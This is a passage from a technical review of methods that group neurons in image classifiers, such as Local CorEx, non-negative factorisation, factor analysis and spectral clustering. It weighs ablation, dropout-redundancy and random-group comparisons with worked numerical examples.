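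The labels work better for digits that are common in the cluster. In the first hidden layer, deleting the neurons tied to the logit for 8 affected clusters 12 and 13 almost exclusively, which together contain 847 eights. In the second hidden layer, however, the neurons tied to the logit for 8 mattered most for cluster 12 and for cluster 4, where three quarters of the images are threes. Cluster 13, which is almost entirely eights, was unaffected. Kerby and colleagues attribute this to the position of the lower loop. The group affects pixels on the left of that loop, which is further to the left in cluster 13 than in cluster 12. If they are right, the group represents a stroke in a particular place, which some eights share with many threes, and calling it a group for 8 would be misleading.

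### Turning activations back into images

To see what a group represents, Kerby and colleagues trained a decoder, a separate network that produces an image from hidden activations. The activations come from the classifier's early layers, whose weights stay frozen while the decoder learns to reconstruct the original digits. After training, the decoder can produce an image from any list of activations, including a list that no real image produced.

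Kerby and colleagues averaged the activations over all the images in cluster 16. They then added the mutual information between each neuron and a factor to that neuron's average, and decoded the result. They also subtracted the same amounts from the averages and decoded again. Neurons strongly linked to the factor change a lot and the rest hardly change, so differences between the decoded images should show what the group contributes.

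The factor tied to the logit for 4 in the first hidden layer changed the curve at the top left of the digit, making a 4 look more like a 9. The matching factor in the second hidden layer changed how the strokes meet near the top, where a 4 and a 9 differ most. The factors tied to the logits for 0, 2 and 6 changed the base of the 4, the height of its crossbar and its upper-left arm. In cluster 12, the factors changed various features of the 8, such as the thickness where its two loops meet.

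The pictures are also less reliable because mutual information has no sign. If two neurons have correlations of 0.8 and −0.8 with a factor, Kerby and colleagues' procedure raises both activations by 0.51, although in real images one tends to fall when the other rises. This can create a combination of activations that real digits never produce, and the decoder's picture may not show the factor's effect. Using the signed correlations would have avoided this. The size of the change is also arbitrary, since a nat has no fixed relation to the scale of a neuron's activations.

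The decoder is also separate from the classifier, so a visible change in the picture need not affect the classifier's answer. For example, the factors tied to 0, 2 and 6 changed similar parts of the digit in both hidden layers, and if anything changed them more in the second. Yet deleting the corresponding neurons did widespread damage in the first hidden layer and very little in the second. Kerby and colleagues take the similar pictures as a sign that the correlation structure carries over from one layer to the next. That may be so, but the pictures don't show how much the classifier relies on a group.

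A more direct test would be to pass the altered activations through the rest of the classifier and check whether the logit for 4 rises or falls. Kerby and colleagues report no such test, so their evidence about what the network uses comes entirely from deleting groups. They did not establish whether amplifying a group makes the network more likely to answer 4.

### Dropout and redundancy

The preprint also uses Linear CorEx to study redundancy. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons on each training pass, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. A common assumption is that networks respond by keeping the same information in several neurons. If so, neurons in a layer trained with dropout should depend on one another more, giving the layer a higher total correlation.

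Kerby and colleagues trained ten pairs of classifiers with two hidden layers and ten pairs with three. The two networks in each pair started from the same weights and differed only in that one was trained with dropout, which switched off half the neurons at a time. Kerby and colleagues then ran the images of cluster 16 through each network, fitted Linear CorEx to each hidden layer separately, and added up the total correlation that the first five factors explained.

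| Network | Hidden layer | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | First | 31.2 ± 1.6 | 27.2 ± 2.0 |
| Two hidden layers | Second | 51.9 ± 2.8 | 98.1 ± 4.4 |
| Three hidden layers | First | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 26.4 ± 1.2 |
| Three hidden layers | Second | 40.8 ± 2.8 | 95.9 ± 3.2 |
| Three hidden layers | Third | 76.1 ± 4.6 | 162.4 ± 8.5 |

Dropout slightly reduced the total correlation in the first layer and roughly doubled it in every later layer. Kerby and colleagues suggest that the first layer extracts simple features, such as patches of neighbouring pixels, which gain little from being spread over more neurons. Later layers have more useful features, which the network can protect from dropout by storing them in several neurons.

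Total correlation can double even if the number of neurons carrying copies does not. For two Gaussian neurons, raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the total correlation from 0.83 to 1.96 nats. Much of the increase in the table could come from neurons that were already similar and became almost identical.

Other experiments support the idea that dropout creates redundancy. Lange and colleagues found that dropout sharpened the boundaries between groups of neurons, because the neurons within a group became near-copies of one another. They had expected it to blur the boundaries by spreading each function over many neurons. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, measured redundancy directly, as information about a target that several neurons each provide separately. In their networks,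 which had only two hidden layers of ten neurons and learned simple logic tasks, dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers.

The evidence on the first layer conflicts. Lange and colleagues found that dropout affected the first hidden layer more than the second, whereas Kerby and colleagues found more redundancy only in later layers. The studies are not directly comparable. Lange and colleagues used layers of 64 neurons and measured the contrast between groups, while Kerby and colleagues measured the total dependence that five factors explain, and only for images of fours and nines. The explanation about simple features in the first layer remains a guess until someone applies both measures to the same networks.

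A network with more redundancy should survive the loss of more neurons. Proca and colleagues trained a network with dropout to copy one of its two inputs, and it kept working until they had removed over half its neurons. A network that had to combine both inputs stayed fragile even with dropout if they removed the neurons that carried information jointly with others. Kerby and colleagues do not report deleting groups from their paired networks. Doing so would have shown whether the higher total correlation makes recognition of a digit harder to damage.

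### How specific the damage was

Kerby and colleagues conclude that deleting the neurons behind a class affected "only that main class". Their results do not support this wording, because the damage fell on clusters with nearly equal numbers of fours and nines. The workshop paper's discussion of the second hidden layer more accurately describes the affected data as two of the ten classes. The preprint also says that the leading factor in that layer is mostly associated with the logits for both 4 and 9.

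Accuracy by image cluster cannot show which of the two digits the damaged network classified less accurately. If it labelled every 9 in cluster 16 as a 4 but still classified the 4s correctly, accuracy would fall to about 59%. If it instead labelled only the 4s wrongly, as 9s, accuracy would fall to about 40%. A fall to 80% could therefore come from errors on either digit or both. Even separate accuracies for the two digits could mislead, because a network that has lost the feature separating 4s from 9s might label them all as 9s and so have high accuracy on 9s. A table of true digits against predicted digits would show which errors the network made, but neither version of the paper includes one.

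Kerby and colleagues also fitted the factors and measured the accuracies on the same test images. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls the general problem circular analysis, or "double dipping", in which researchers use the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. The problem seems fairly mild here. Kerby and colleagues chose neurons for their mutual information with a factor, not for the damage that deleting them caused. They also fitted the factors to cluster 16 alone, but the damage extended to clusters 2 and 10, whose 638 fours and 724 nines played no part in the fit, so the group's importance is clearly not an accident of the images in cluster 16.

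*Circuit Breaking* (2023) describes a cleaner test on another small MNIST network. The experimenters used 30 example images of a digit, such as 3, to learn which connections to cut, then measured accuracy on held-out images. They had merged the ten digits into five pairs so that cutting off the output for 3 would also harm the digit paired with it. Cutting 400 of about 38,000 connections reduced accuracy on threes from nearly perfect to 21%, about chance, while accuracy on other digits fell only from 99% to 97%. This shows that damage can be almost confined to one digit. But the method starts from labelled examples and searches for exactly this kind of damage. It also cuts single connections, so a neuron can lose its role in recognising threes and keep its other roles, whereas deleting the neuron would remove them all.

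The hand-picked group sizes also make the two factors in cluster 16 hard to compare. In the second hidden layer, Kerby and colleagues deleted 80 neurons for one factor and 50 for the other without explaining why. For cluster 12, they deleted 50 for both factors in the same layer. The 30 extra neurons may account for some of the difference in damage between the cluster 16 factors. Plotting accuracy against the number of deleted neurons, from a few up to the whole layer, would show whether the results depend on these choices.

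Most importantly, neither version reports deleting random groups of the same size for comparison. Kerby and colleagues find it remarkable that most clusters survived the loss of a quarter of a layer, but this may be normal. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) found that removing small random parts of single layers from a larger MNIST network changed accuracy only marginally. When they removed a random half of a layer 100 times and averaged the results, accuracy fell most on sevens and least on threes, so some digits are more vulnerable than others even when the neurons are chosen at random. The comparison is simple to make. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) switched off 22 neurons linked to angry and happy speech in an audio model. Switching off the same number of random neurons had smaller and more scattered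 effects.

Fours and nines may be vulnerable in this way in Kerby and colleagues' network. Clusters 2, 10 and 16 are among the worst affected in five of the eight deletions, including one that used a factor fitted to eights and threes. Fours and nines look so similar that a small disturbance anywhere in the network might cause it to confuse them.

But general vulnerability cannot explain the difference between clusters 16 and 12. Kerby and colleagues twice deleted 50 neurons from the first hidden layer of the same classifier. Deleting the neurons tied to the logit for 4 in cluster 16 reduced accuracy on fours and nines but hardly affected eights, while deleting those tied to the logit for 8 in cluster 12 reduced accuracy on eights and left fours and nines almost unaffected. If fours and nines were affected only because they are easy to disrupt, both deletions should have reduced accuracy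 on them. This is good evidence that Local CorEx can pick out neurons with different roles in classification, although two random groups might occasionally differ this much by chance.

The implications for distributed representations are less clear. When Kerby and colleagues deleted the first-layer neurons tied to 0, 2 and 6, the classifier got worse at recognizing fours and nines as well as sixes. This could mean that single neurons help with several digits, as in a distributed representation, or that the group of 50 combines some neurons that matter for sixes with others that matter for fours and nines. Kerby and colleagues do not say how many neurons their groups share. Two random groups of 50 from a layer of 200 would share 12 or 13 neurons on average. If the groups tied to 4 and 8 share far fewer, the first hidden layer keeps these digits more separate than chance would. If they share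 about as many or more, each group's effect on its own digits must depend largely on the neurons it does not share.

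## Factor models of convolutional image classifiers

Researchers had been grouping neurons by their activations since at least 2016, although Kerby and colleagues believed Local CorEx to be the first unsupervised method for analysing groups of hidden neurons. Most of this earlier work concerns convolutional networks, the usual design for classifying photographs. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and applies the same weights at every position. Each filter produces a map of activations called a channel. An analyst can treat each channel as one neuron, or treat every position in every channel as a neuron, in which case a layer with 20 channels of 4 by 4 positions has 320 neurons rather than 20.

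### TreeView

Thiagarajan, Kailkhura and colleagues (2016), in *TreeView*, grouped neurons in order to explain single predictions. They reasoned that in a distributed representation several neurons can capture the same aspect of the data, so the neurons should fall into groups. They worked only with fully connected networks, though they thought the approach could extend to other designs. It has five steps:

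1. Record a layer's activations over the training set, and divide the neurons into K groups with similar activation patterns. (Thiagarajan and colleagues call these groups factors, but the method infers no latent variable.)
2. For each group, sort the training examples into clusters using only that group's activations. Every example now has K cluster labels, one per group.
3. For each group, train a random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote, to predict the cluster label from the original input.
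4. Train a single decision tree to predict the class from the K cluster labels.
5. To explain a prediction, follow the example's path through that tree. Each step on the path uses one neuron group, and the display marks the classes that the group rules out.

The demonstration used 2,310 small patches of outdoor photographs from seven classes, each described by 19 measurements, and a network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 neurons. For one correctly classified patch, the first group on the path ruled out the classes grass, path, sky and window, and it took three more groups to rule out cement. For a window patch that the network misclassified, the groups could not clearly separate window from foliage.

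Such a display may reveal little about the network. Thiagarajan and colleagues report accuracies of 96% and 94% as evidence that the decision tree is a good substitute for the network, without making clear which score belongs to which. Two classifiers with those scores could still disagree on as many as 10% of examples if they made their mistakes on different examples. For a new example, the random forests assign the cluster labels from the input alone, and the decision tree uses those labels, so the explanation can be produced without running the network. Thiagarajan and colleagues showed that the groups carry information about the classes, but they did not delete any group to test whether the network uses them.

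### Non-negative factorisation by hand

Sorting neurons by similarity usually puts each neuron in one group. Non-negative factorisation lets a neuron belong to several groups to different degrees. It approximates the activation matrix A as a product,

A ≈ OF

where O has one row per neuron and one column per factor, and F has one row per factor and one column per image. The entries of O are the loadings, and those of F are the strengths of each factor in each image. The rule against negative entries suits the many networks that replace negative sums with zero, since their activations are never negative either. As *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out, the constraint also encourages zeros in both matrices, which means smaller groups and fewer factors per image.

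A small example has four neurons and two factors. The neurons' loadings are (2, 1, 0, 1) on the first factor and (0, 0, 3, 1) on the second. The strengths of the two factors are (2, 0) in an image of a 4, (0, 2) in an image of a 6, and (1, 1) in an image of a badly written digit.

| Neuron | Loading on factor 1 | Loading on factor 2 | Image of a 4 | Image of a 6 | Badly written digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
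| 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Neuron 4 has an activation of 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2 for the digit 4 and 1 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2 for the digit 6. It belongs to both groups and cannot distinguish the two digits on its own. Ordinary factor analysis would not find it here, because subtracting its average leaves a row of zeros. Non-negative factorisation does not subtract the average, so it can find neurons that are steadily active for a class as well as those whose activation varies. However, a neuron with much the same activation for every image will also load on many factors, whether or not it helps to tell classes apart.

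In practice only A is known, and an algorithm has to find O and F. The usual one starts with random positive numbers and repeatedly multiplies each entry by a correction. For the loadings the rule is

O ← O × (AFᵀ) / (OFFᵀ)

with the multiplication and division done entry by entry. Suppose that F is already right and neuron 1 starts with loadings of 1 and 1. Its row of AFᵀ is (10, 2) and its row of OFFᵀ is (6, 6), so the loadings become 1.67 and 0.33. Another round gives 1.92 and 0.20, and they go on approaching the true values of 2 and 0. A positive number multiplied by a positive correction stays positive, so the constraint takes care of itself. The full algorithm updates F in the same way, in turn with O.

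The constraint rules out most of the rotations that cause problems in factor analysis, but not always all of them. Suppose the data contain only two images, with factor strengths (2, 1) and (1, 2). The activations of the four neurons are then (4, 2, 3, 3) and (2, 1, 6, 3). The original loadings reproduce these exactly. Loadings of (2, 1, 1.5, 1.5) and (1, 0.5, 3, 1.5) also do so if each image contains just one of the new factors, at strength 2. In this solution, all four neurons belong to both groups. Whether neurons look shared can therefore depend on whether the data include images with only one of the original factors.

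### Factorising pixels, images and neurons together

Uday Singh Saini and Evangelos Papalexakis of the University of California, Riverside, developed a version that covers several layers at once. In its fullest form, which Saini and Papalexakis (2022) describe in *Multi-aspect Matrix Factorization based Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, the aim is to minimise

Σᵢ ‖Dᵢ − PᵢF‖² + Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − OⱼF‖² + λ_P Σᵢ ‖Pᵢ‖² + λ_O Σⱼ ‖Oⱼ‖² + λ_F ‖F‖²

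Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Dᵢ holds the pixels of colour channel i, with one column per image, and Aⱼ is the activation matrix of layer j. Pᵢ and Oⱼ hold the loadings of the pixels and the neurons. The last three terms discourage large entries. All the factor matrices must be non-negative, and the user can also fix the length of each column of loadings, since otherwise doubling a column of loadings and halving the matching row of F would change nothing. (For layers with negative activations, Saini and Papalexakis suggest a semi-non-negative variant.)

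The same F appears in every term, so each factor has a single strength per image, which has to account for the image's pixels and its activations in every layer. A factor therefore links a set of images to a pattern of pixels and to one neuron group per layer. Every entry counts equally in the sum, so layers with many neurons or large activations have more influence on F.

Saini and Papalexakis fitted 20 factors to a ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-100. This is a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, which its makers sorted into 20 superclasses such as trees and people. The network's accuracy was about 74%. To connect a factor with classes, they added up its strengths over the images of each class and listed the classes with the highest totals. They used the labels only at this point, after the fit. Saini and Papalexakis (2020), in *Analyzing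 Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, list all 20 factors, including these:

| Classes with the highest totals | Superclass with the highest total |
|---|---|
| Boy, woman, girl, baby | People |
| Willow, maple, pine, oak | Trees |
| Oak, willow, maple, pine | Trees |
| Shark, dolphin, whale | Fish and aquatic mammals |
| Motorcycle, bicycle, tiger | Vehicles |
| Caterpillar, skunk, worm | Reptiles |

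Most factors are easy to name, but they correspond to broad kinds of image rather than single classes, as expected with 20 factors for 100 classes. Two factors are for trees, and the factor named "reptiles" has no reptile among its leading classes.

To measure how much these kinds of image share neurons, Saini and Papalexakis compared the columns of Oⱼ by cosine similarity. For non-negative loadings, this runs from 0 (no neurons in common) to 1 (the same neurons in the same proportions). In the worked example, it is 0.13 for the original loadings. The similarities between different factors shrank from the earliest of the three layers they compared to the deepest, and they found the same trend in VGG-11, another convolutional network. Neurons in early layers thus take part in many factors and those in later layers in fewer, so the representation seems to become less distributed with depth,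 at least at the level of superclasses.

The size of the overlap is less trustworthy than the trend. The alternative solution to the worked example gives a cosine similarity of 0.85 instead of 0.13 for the same activations. Sharing F across layers makes the trend more reliable, because switching solutions would change the loadings in all layers together and could not easily affect one layer alone. But some of the overlap in early layers may come from neurons that are active for nearly every image, like neuron 4. Saini and Papalexakis found that the results hardly change when λ_F varies from 0.001 to 1 (the similarity between solutions was at least 0.95), but they compared the images' factor strengths, not the neurons' loadings.

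An earlier paper, *A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network* (Saini and Papalexakis, 2018), found that in a network trained on MNIST, neurons active for 9s were also active for 1s and 6s, while neurons active for 0s were different from those active for 3s and 8s. The overlap between 9s and 6s might reflect the loop they share, but Saini and Papalexakis had deliberately trained the network badly, on one digit at a time, beginning with 9. It ended up with 9% accuracy, recognising most 9s and little else, so we can infer little from it about how a working classifier divides its neurons.

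Saini and Papalexakis (2018), in *Characterizing & Exploring Deep CNN Representations Using Factorization*, trained networks badly to see whether the factorisation would reveal it. As they increased the share of training images used from 25% to 100%, accuracy rose from 83% to 95%, and the better networks needed more factors to reach the same reconstruction error. They suggest that the number of factors needed could show when to stop training without labelled test data. However, larger activations would also raise the error, so a better network may not always have a richer set of factors.

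Saini and Papalexakis checked their factors mainly by comparing pictures. For the leading image of each factor, they kept the half of the pixels with the highest loadings and compared the result with the output of LIME, which estimates how parts of an image affect a prediction, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients for the same purpose. These pixels often covered the object, but for some factors they covered the background. The comparisons concern the pixel loadings and do not test the neuron groups.

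Saini and Papalexakis's best evidence about whether the network uses their factors comes from TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). TCAV takes example images of a concept, trains a linear classifier to separate their activations from those of random images, and measures whether a small step in the resulting direction would raise the logit for a class. Saini and Papalexakis took a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and factorised its responses to CIFAR-100 images. One factor combined dolphins, whales and plains. When they used its images as the concept, the most sensitive classes were ship, airplane and bird. They attribute this to the blue backgrounds that all of these tend to have. A version fitted to activations alone in 2020 also had a factor for whales, rockets, dolphins and the sea, so such groupings don't seem to depend on the pixel terms in the objective.

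So the network's output responds to directions associated with some factors. But TCAV derives the direction from the factor's images, not from the loadings in Oⱼ, and it measures the effect of only very small steps. Saini and Papalexakis did not remove any neuron group, so their work links the groups to kinds of image but does not show that the network needs them.

### Factor analysis of a whole layer

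López-González, Gómez-Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Layer factor analysis in convolutional neural networks for explainability*, used classical factor analysis. Their method, ELFA-CNNs, treats the channels of a layer as the observed variables and calls the latent factors "essential features". It produces a table of correlations with a row for each channel and a column for each factor. A large positive or negative value means that the factor strongly influences the channel. Unlike non-negative factorisation, the method can therefore represent a channel that becomes less active as a factor increases.

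Factor analysis can also be used to check whether the model suits a layer, by comparing the covariances that the loadings imply with those in the data. For example, if two standardised channels have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on the only factor, the model implies a correlation of 0.72, so a measured correlation of 0.75 leaves a residual of 0.03. López-González and colleagues introduce three measures of fit based on covariance matrices, and conclude that convolutional layers fit a factor model adequately. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DeepLabv3+ (a network that labels every pixel of an image) on CIFAR-10, photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and street scenes. However, a good fit does not tie a factor to a class, and they instead use heat maps to locate the factors in images.

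López-González, Gómez-Silva and colleagues (2024) then used the factors for pruning, which means permanently removing filters to make a network smaller and faster. In *Preserving the essential features in CNNs*, they kept the filters that best retain the essential features of each layer and removed the rest. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, this cut the number of parameters by 89.1% and the amount of computation by 83.8%, and lost less accuracy than the methods they compared it with.

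The factors can also help diagnose other pruning rules. *Efficient CNNs in computer vision from an explanatory perspective* (López-González, Besada-Portas and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of ranking the channels in the first layer of VGG-16. One ranks a channel by the total size of the weights that connect it to the next layer, and the other multiplies that total by how much the channel's activations vary. For almost every essential feature, the rule based on weights alone kept at least one strongly correlated channel. The rule that included variation kept mainly the first few features and lost the others.

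The pruning results are loosely consistent with this. After ten rounds of retraining, the method that ranked by weights alone had lost 0.73 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 3.26 for the method that included variation. But the second method had also removed 40.9% of the parameters, compared with 14.1% for the first. After 40 rounds, both pruned networks were slightly more accurate than the original.

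Pruning cannot replace ablation as a test of what a network uses, because retraining lets the network relearn its task with the channels that remain. Pruning experiments also measure accuracy over all classes together. López-González and colleagues' experiments therefore show that the factors are useful for choosing channels to keep, but they do not show which channels the original network relied on to recognise any particular class.

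### From reconstructing activations to preserving predictions

All these factor models are fitted to reproduce activations or their covariances, regardless of how much an error affects the output. If a neuron's weight to a logit is 30, an error of 0.1 in its activation changes the logit by 3, enough to multiply the odds of that class by about 20.

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, showed that this problem occurs in practice with non-negative factorisation. They factorised the last hidden layer of a ResNet-34 for one class at a time, using only images that the network classified correctly, then replaced the activations with their reconstructions. With CRAFT, an established non-negative factorisation method, accuracy on images of trains fell from 100% to 40%. FACE adds a term to the objective that penalises changes in the network's predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler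 (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The table gives averages over ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ICE is another earlier method based on non-negative factorisation.

| Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence of predictions | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
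| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 |

ICE reproduces the activations best and the predictions worst. FACE's low divergence is expected because the method minimises it, so the deletion score is better evidence. This score measures how quickly accuracy falls as Bhusal and colleagues remove the most important factors one by one, and higher scores mean a faster fall.

Removing a factor changes the activations less than deleting its neurons does. In the worked example, the badly written digit has activations (2, 1, 3, 2). Removing factor 1 leaves (0, 0, 3, 1), with factor 2 intact, whereas deleting every neuron in factor 1's group leaves (0, 0, 3, 0) and damages factor 2. This makes factor deletion better suited to a distributed representation. Bhusal and colleagues' scores show that the classifier depends on the factors to recognise the class being tested. But each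 score covers images of a single class, so a factor whose removal ruined recognition of every class would score just as well as one specific to that class.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) compares classes and factorises a matrix of channel contributions instead of activations. A contribution estimates how much a channel raises or lowers the network's highest logit. A highly active channel can have a small or negative contribution. In a simple linear readout, for example, a channel with activation 4 and weight 0.01 contributes 0.04, while a channel with activation 1 and weight −2 contributes −2.

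They computed contributions for 50,000 ImageNet images in ResNet-50 and decomposed them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct each image's contributions from a few patterns in a large set. They used three times as many patterns as channels, whereas ordinary factor models assume fewer factors than neurons. They fitted the autoencoder without class labels, then found the patterns whose strength correlated best with each class and removed the channels with the largest weights in those patterns.

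For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. When only the selected channels were kept, the network could recognise little except black widows. Melander and colleagues repeated the comparison across ImageNet's classes, each time measuring accuracy on the target class and on another class chosen at random. They had to remove fewer channels to abolish recognition of the target when the groups were based on contributions than when they were based on activations. This agrees with Lange and colleagues' finding in small MNIST networks that neurons with similar responses often differ in their effects on the output.

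## Are the groups better than random ones?

Kerby and colleagues did not delete random groups for comparison, but Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) made comparison with random groups central to their study, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They asked whether ordinary image classifiers are locally specialised, meaning that particular groups of neurons carry out sub-tasks a person could understand. Judging this by eye would take too long, so they chose measurable signs of specialisation and checked whether their groups showed them more often than random groups did.

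### Dividing the network

Hod and colleagues turn the network into a graph instead of inferring latent factors. Each point in the graph is a neuron, or a whole channel in convolutional layers, and each pair of points has a connection strength. They tried two measures of strength. The first is the size of the weight between two neurons, which requires no data but connects only neurons in adjacent layers. The second is the squared Spearman correlation between two neurons' activations over many images. Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of values, so it also detects curved relationships, as long as they only rise or only fall. Squaring removes the sign, so two neurons that always move in opposite directions count as strongly connected.

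A standard algorithm called spectral clustering then divides the neurons into k groups, so that connections are strong within groups and weak between them. More precisely, it looks for a division with a small normalised cut:

½ Σ W(group, rest) / vol(group)

W is the total strength of the connections that leave a group. The volume, vol, is the sum of each neuron's total connection strength over the neurons in the group. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, as do neurons 3 and 4, and every other pair has a correlation of 0.1. The connection strengths are the squared correlations, 0.81 and 0.01. Separating {1, 2} from {3, 4} cuts four weak connections with a total strength of 0.04. Each group has a volume of 1.66, so the normalised cut is 0.024. Separating {1, 3} from {2, 4} gives 0.99.

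A large network has too many possible divisions to try them all, so the algorithm solves an easier version of the problem. It computes k eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, uses them to give every neuron k coordinates, and then runs k-means, which assigns each neuron to a single group. Hod and colleagues used 16 groups for small and medium networks and 32 for networks trained on ImageNet. They divided each network in four ways, using two measures of strength and dividing either the whole network at once or one layer at a time. Before testing, they split groups that spanned several layers into one group per layer.

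### Importance, coherence and the Fisher statistic

A group of neurons is important if removing it lowers the network's accuracy. It is coherent if its neurons respond to the same features of the input. Hod and colleagues measured coherence in three ways. The first, the class range, is the difference in lost accuracy between the most and least affected classes. For the second, the visualisation score, they generated an image that activates the group as strongly as possible and recorded how strongly its neurons responded. For the third, they gave this image to the classifier and measured the entropy of the class probabilities, which is low if the image strongly resembles one class.

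They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. A group that does more damage than all 19 ranks first out of 20 and gets a percentile of 0.025, the middle of the lowest twentieth. One that does less damage than all of them gets 0.975. The Fisher statistic combines the percentiles p of a network's n groups:

F = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

If all 20 ranks are equally likely, as expected by chance, the average of −ln p is 0.98. A group that beats every random group contributes 3.69 to the average, while one that loses to all of them contributes 0.03. The statistic is therefore much more sensitive to outstanding groups than to poor ones. If half the groups beat all their random counterparts and the other half lost to all of theirs, F would be 1.86, even though the average rank would be in the middle.

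For this reason, Hod and colleagues also report an effect measure, the average over groups of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the group's own result and μ is the mean result of its random groups. If a group lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points and its random groups lower it by 1 on average, the group scores 1.5. They treat values above 1 as a sign that the groups are better than random ones.

This standard can be too strict for accuracy losses. Suppose nine out of ten random groups cause no loss and the tenth causes a loss of 10 points, so that μ is 1. Another random group would score 0 nine times out of ten and 1.82 otherwise, which averages only 0.18. So an effect measure below 1 doesn't prove that the groups matter less than random ones.

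### What the comparison found

The first table shows the Fisher statistics and the second shows the effect measures. Each range covers the four divisions of a network. For the three smaller networks, the Fisher statistics are averages over five trained copies.

| Network and training images | Importance | Class range | Visualisation score | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.46–2.13 | 0.91–1.03 | 1.21–1.36 | 0.92–1.23 |
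| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.10–1.73 | 0.70–0.94 | 1.02–1.10 | 0.90–0.99 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.15–1.56 | 0.97–2.12 | 1.00–2.67 | 0.97–1.12 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.66–2.54 | 0.49–0.70 | 1.72–1.90 | 0.98–1.19 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | not tested | not tested | 1.87–2.23 | 0.98–1.10 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.29–1.42 | 0.92–1.13 | not tested | not tested |

In the second table, values above 1 favour the groups, except for output entropy, where values below 1 do.

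| Network and training images | Importance | Class range | Visualisation score | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.88–1.12 | 0.65–0.70 | 1.00–1.03 | 0.93–1.11 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 0.81–1.08 | 0.53–0.64 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.97–1.03 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68–0.96 | 0.41–0.70 | 0.87–1.38 | 0.93–1.12 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.06–1.21 | 0.79–0.88 | 1.04–1.08 | 0.99–1.00 |
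| VGG-19, ImageNet | not tested | not tested | 1.05–1.10 | about 1.00 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.93–0.98 | 0.96–0.98 | not tested | not tested |

The groups were important more often than chance in 19 of the 20 comparisons, after a correction for the number of tests. But the effect measure was clearly above 1 in only five, four of them in VGG-16, and it was below 1 in 13. Hod and colleagues conclude that their method finds some unusually important groups in nearly every network, while a typical group may be no more important than a random one. They recommend using it to pick out groups for closer study. The two results may differ partly because the effect measure is strict.

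Redundancy could also make the groups look important, since deleting a group of near-identical neurons removes a signal completely, while deleting a random group usually leaves some copies in place. Hod and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because groups based on correlations should catch copies best but were no more reliably important than groups based on weights. They also tested networks trained without dropout or a penalty on large weights, which should contain fewer copies. The paper prints identical figures for these networks under two different pairs of tests, so at least one set must be a copying error.

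The visualisation score was significantly better than chance in 15 of 20 comparisons. For groups based on correlations, this is partly a result of how the groups were formed. A single image can easily make neurons that rise and fall together react strongly, especially as the score counts strongly negative activations as strong reactions. The groups based on weights are a fairer test, and they scored significantly better than chance in 7 of 10 comparisons.

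The class range, by contrast, was significantly better than chance in only two of 20 comparisons, both for weight-based groups in the CIFAR-10 network. In VGG-16, the Fisher statistics were far below 0.98, so deleting a group spread the damage more evenly over the classes than deleting random neurons did. Output entropy also showed hardly any link to particular classes.

### The hope of one group per class

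Hod and colleagues' results suggest that grouping neurons by their connections or correlations won't produce one group for each class. The groups do seem to have functions, but these functions don't correspond to individual classes.

One of their demonstrations shows how this can happen. They trained fully connected networks on images of two half-width digits side by side, where the correct answer was the last digit of their sum. Almost every group in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image. Reading the left digit is a necessary sub-task, but a 3 on the left can lead to any of the ten answers, depending on the right digit. The left digit alone therefore carries almost no information about the class, and a search for neurons that share information with a logit would miss a group that responds to it.

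The control is also hard to beat on class range, because random deletions can affect classes very unequally. When Meyes and colleagues removed half of the first convolutional layer from a network that classifies handwritten Japanese characters, accuracy fell by 30.9 percentage points on one class and by only 0.4 on another.

Still, Hod and colleagues' experiment was poorly suited to finding one group per class, because it had only 32 groups for 1,000 ImageNet classes. In the convolutional networks, they also left out the fully connected and output layers, where class-specific neurons are more likely. Local CorEx may find more class-specific groups because it fits locally, appends the logits and lets groups overlap, but establishing this would require comparing its groups' class ranges with those of random groups.

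### Active, selective and influential neurons

Meyes and colleagues compared three criteria for deciding which neurons are tied to a class, using small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. They recorded 17,280 neurons over 9,984 test images, then used UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to place neurons with similar activations close together. They coloured each neuron on this map by how active it was for an example of a class, how selective it was for that class, and how removing it affected accuracy on that class.

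For selectivity, they used an index from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*:

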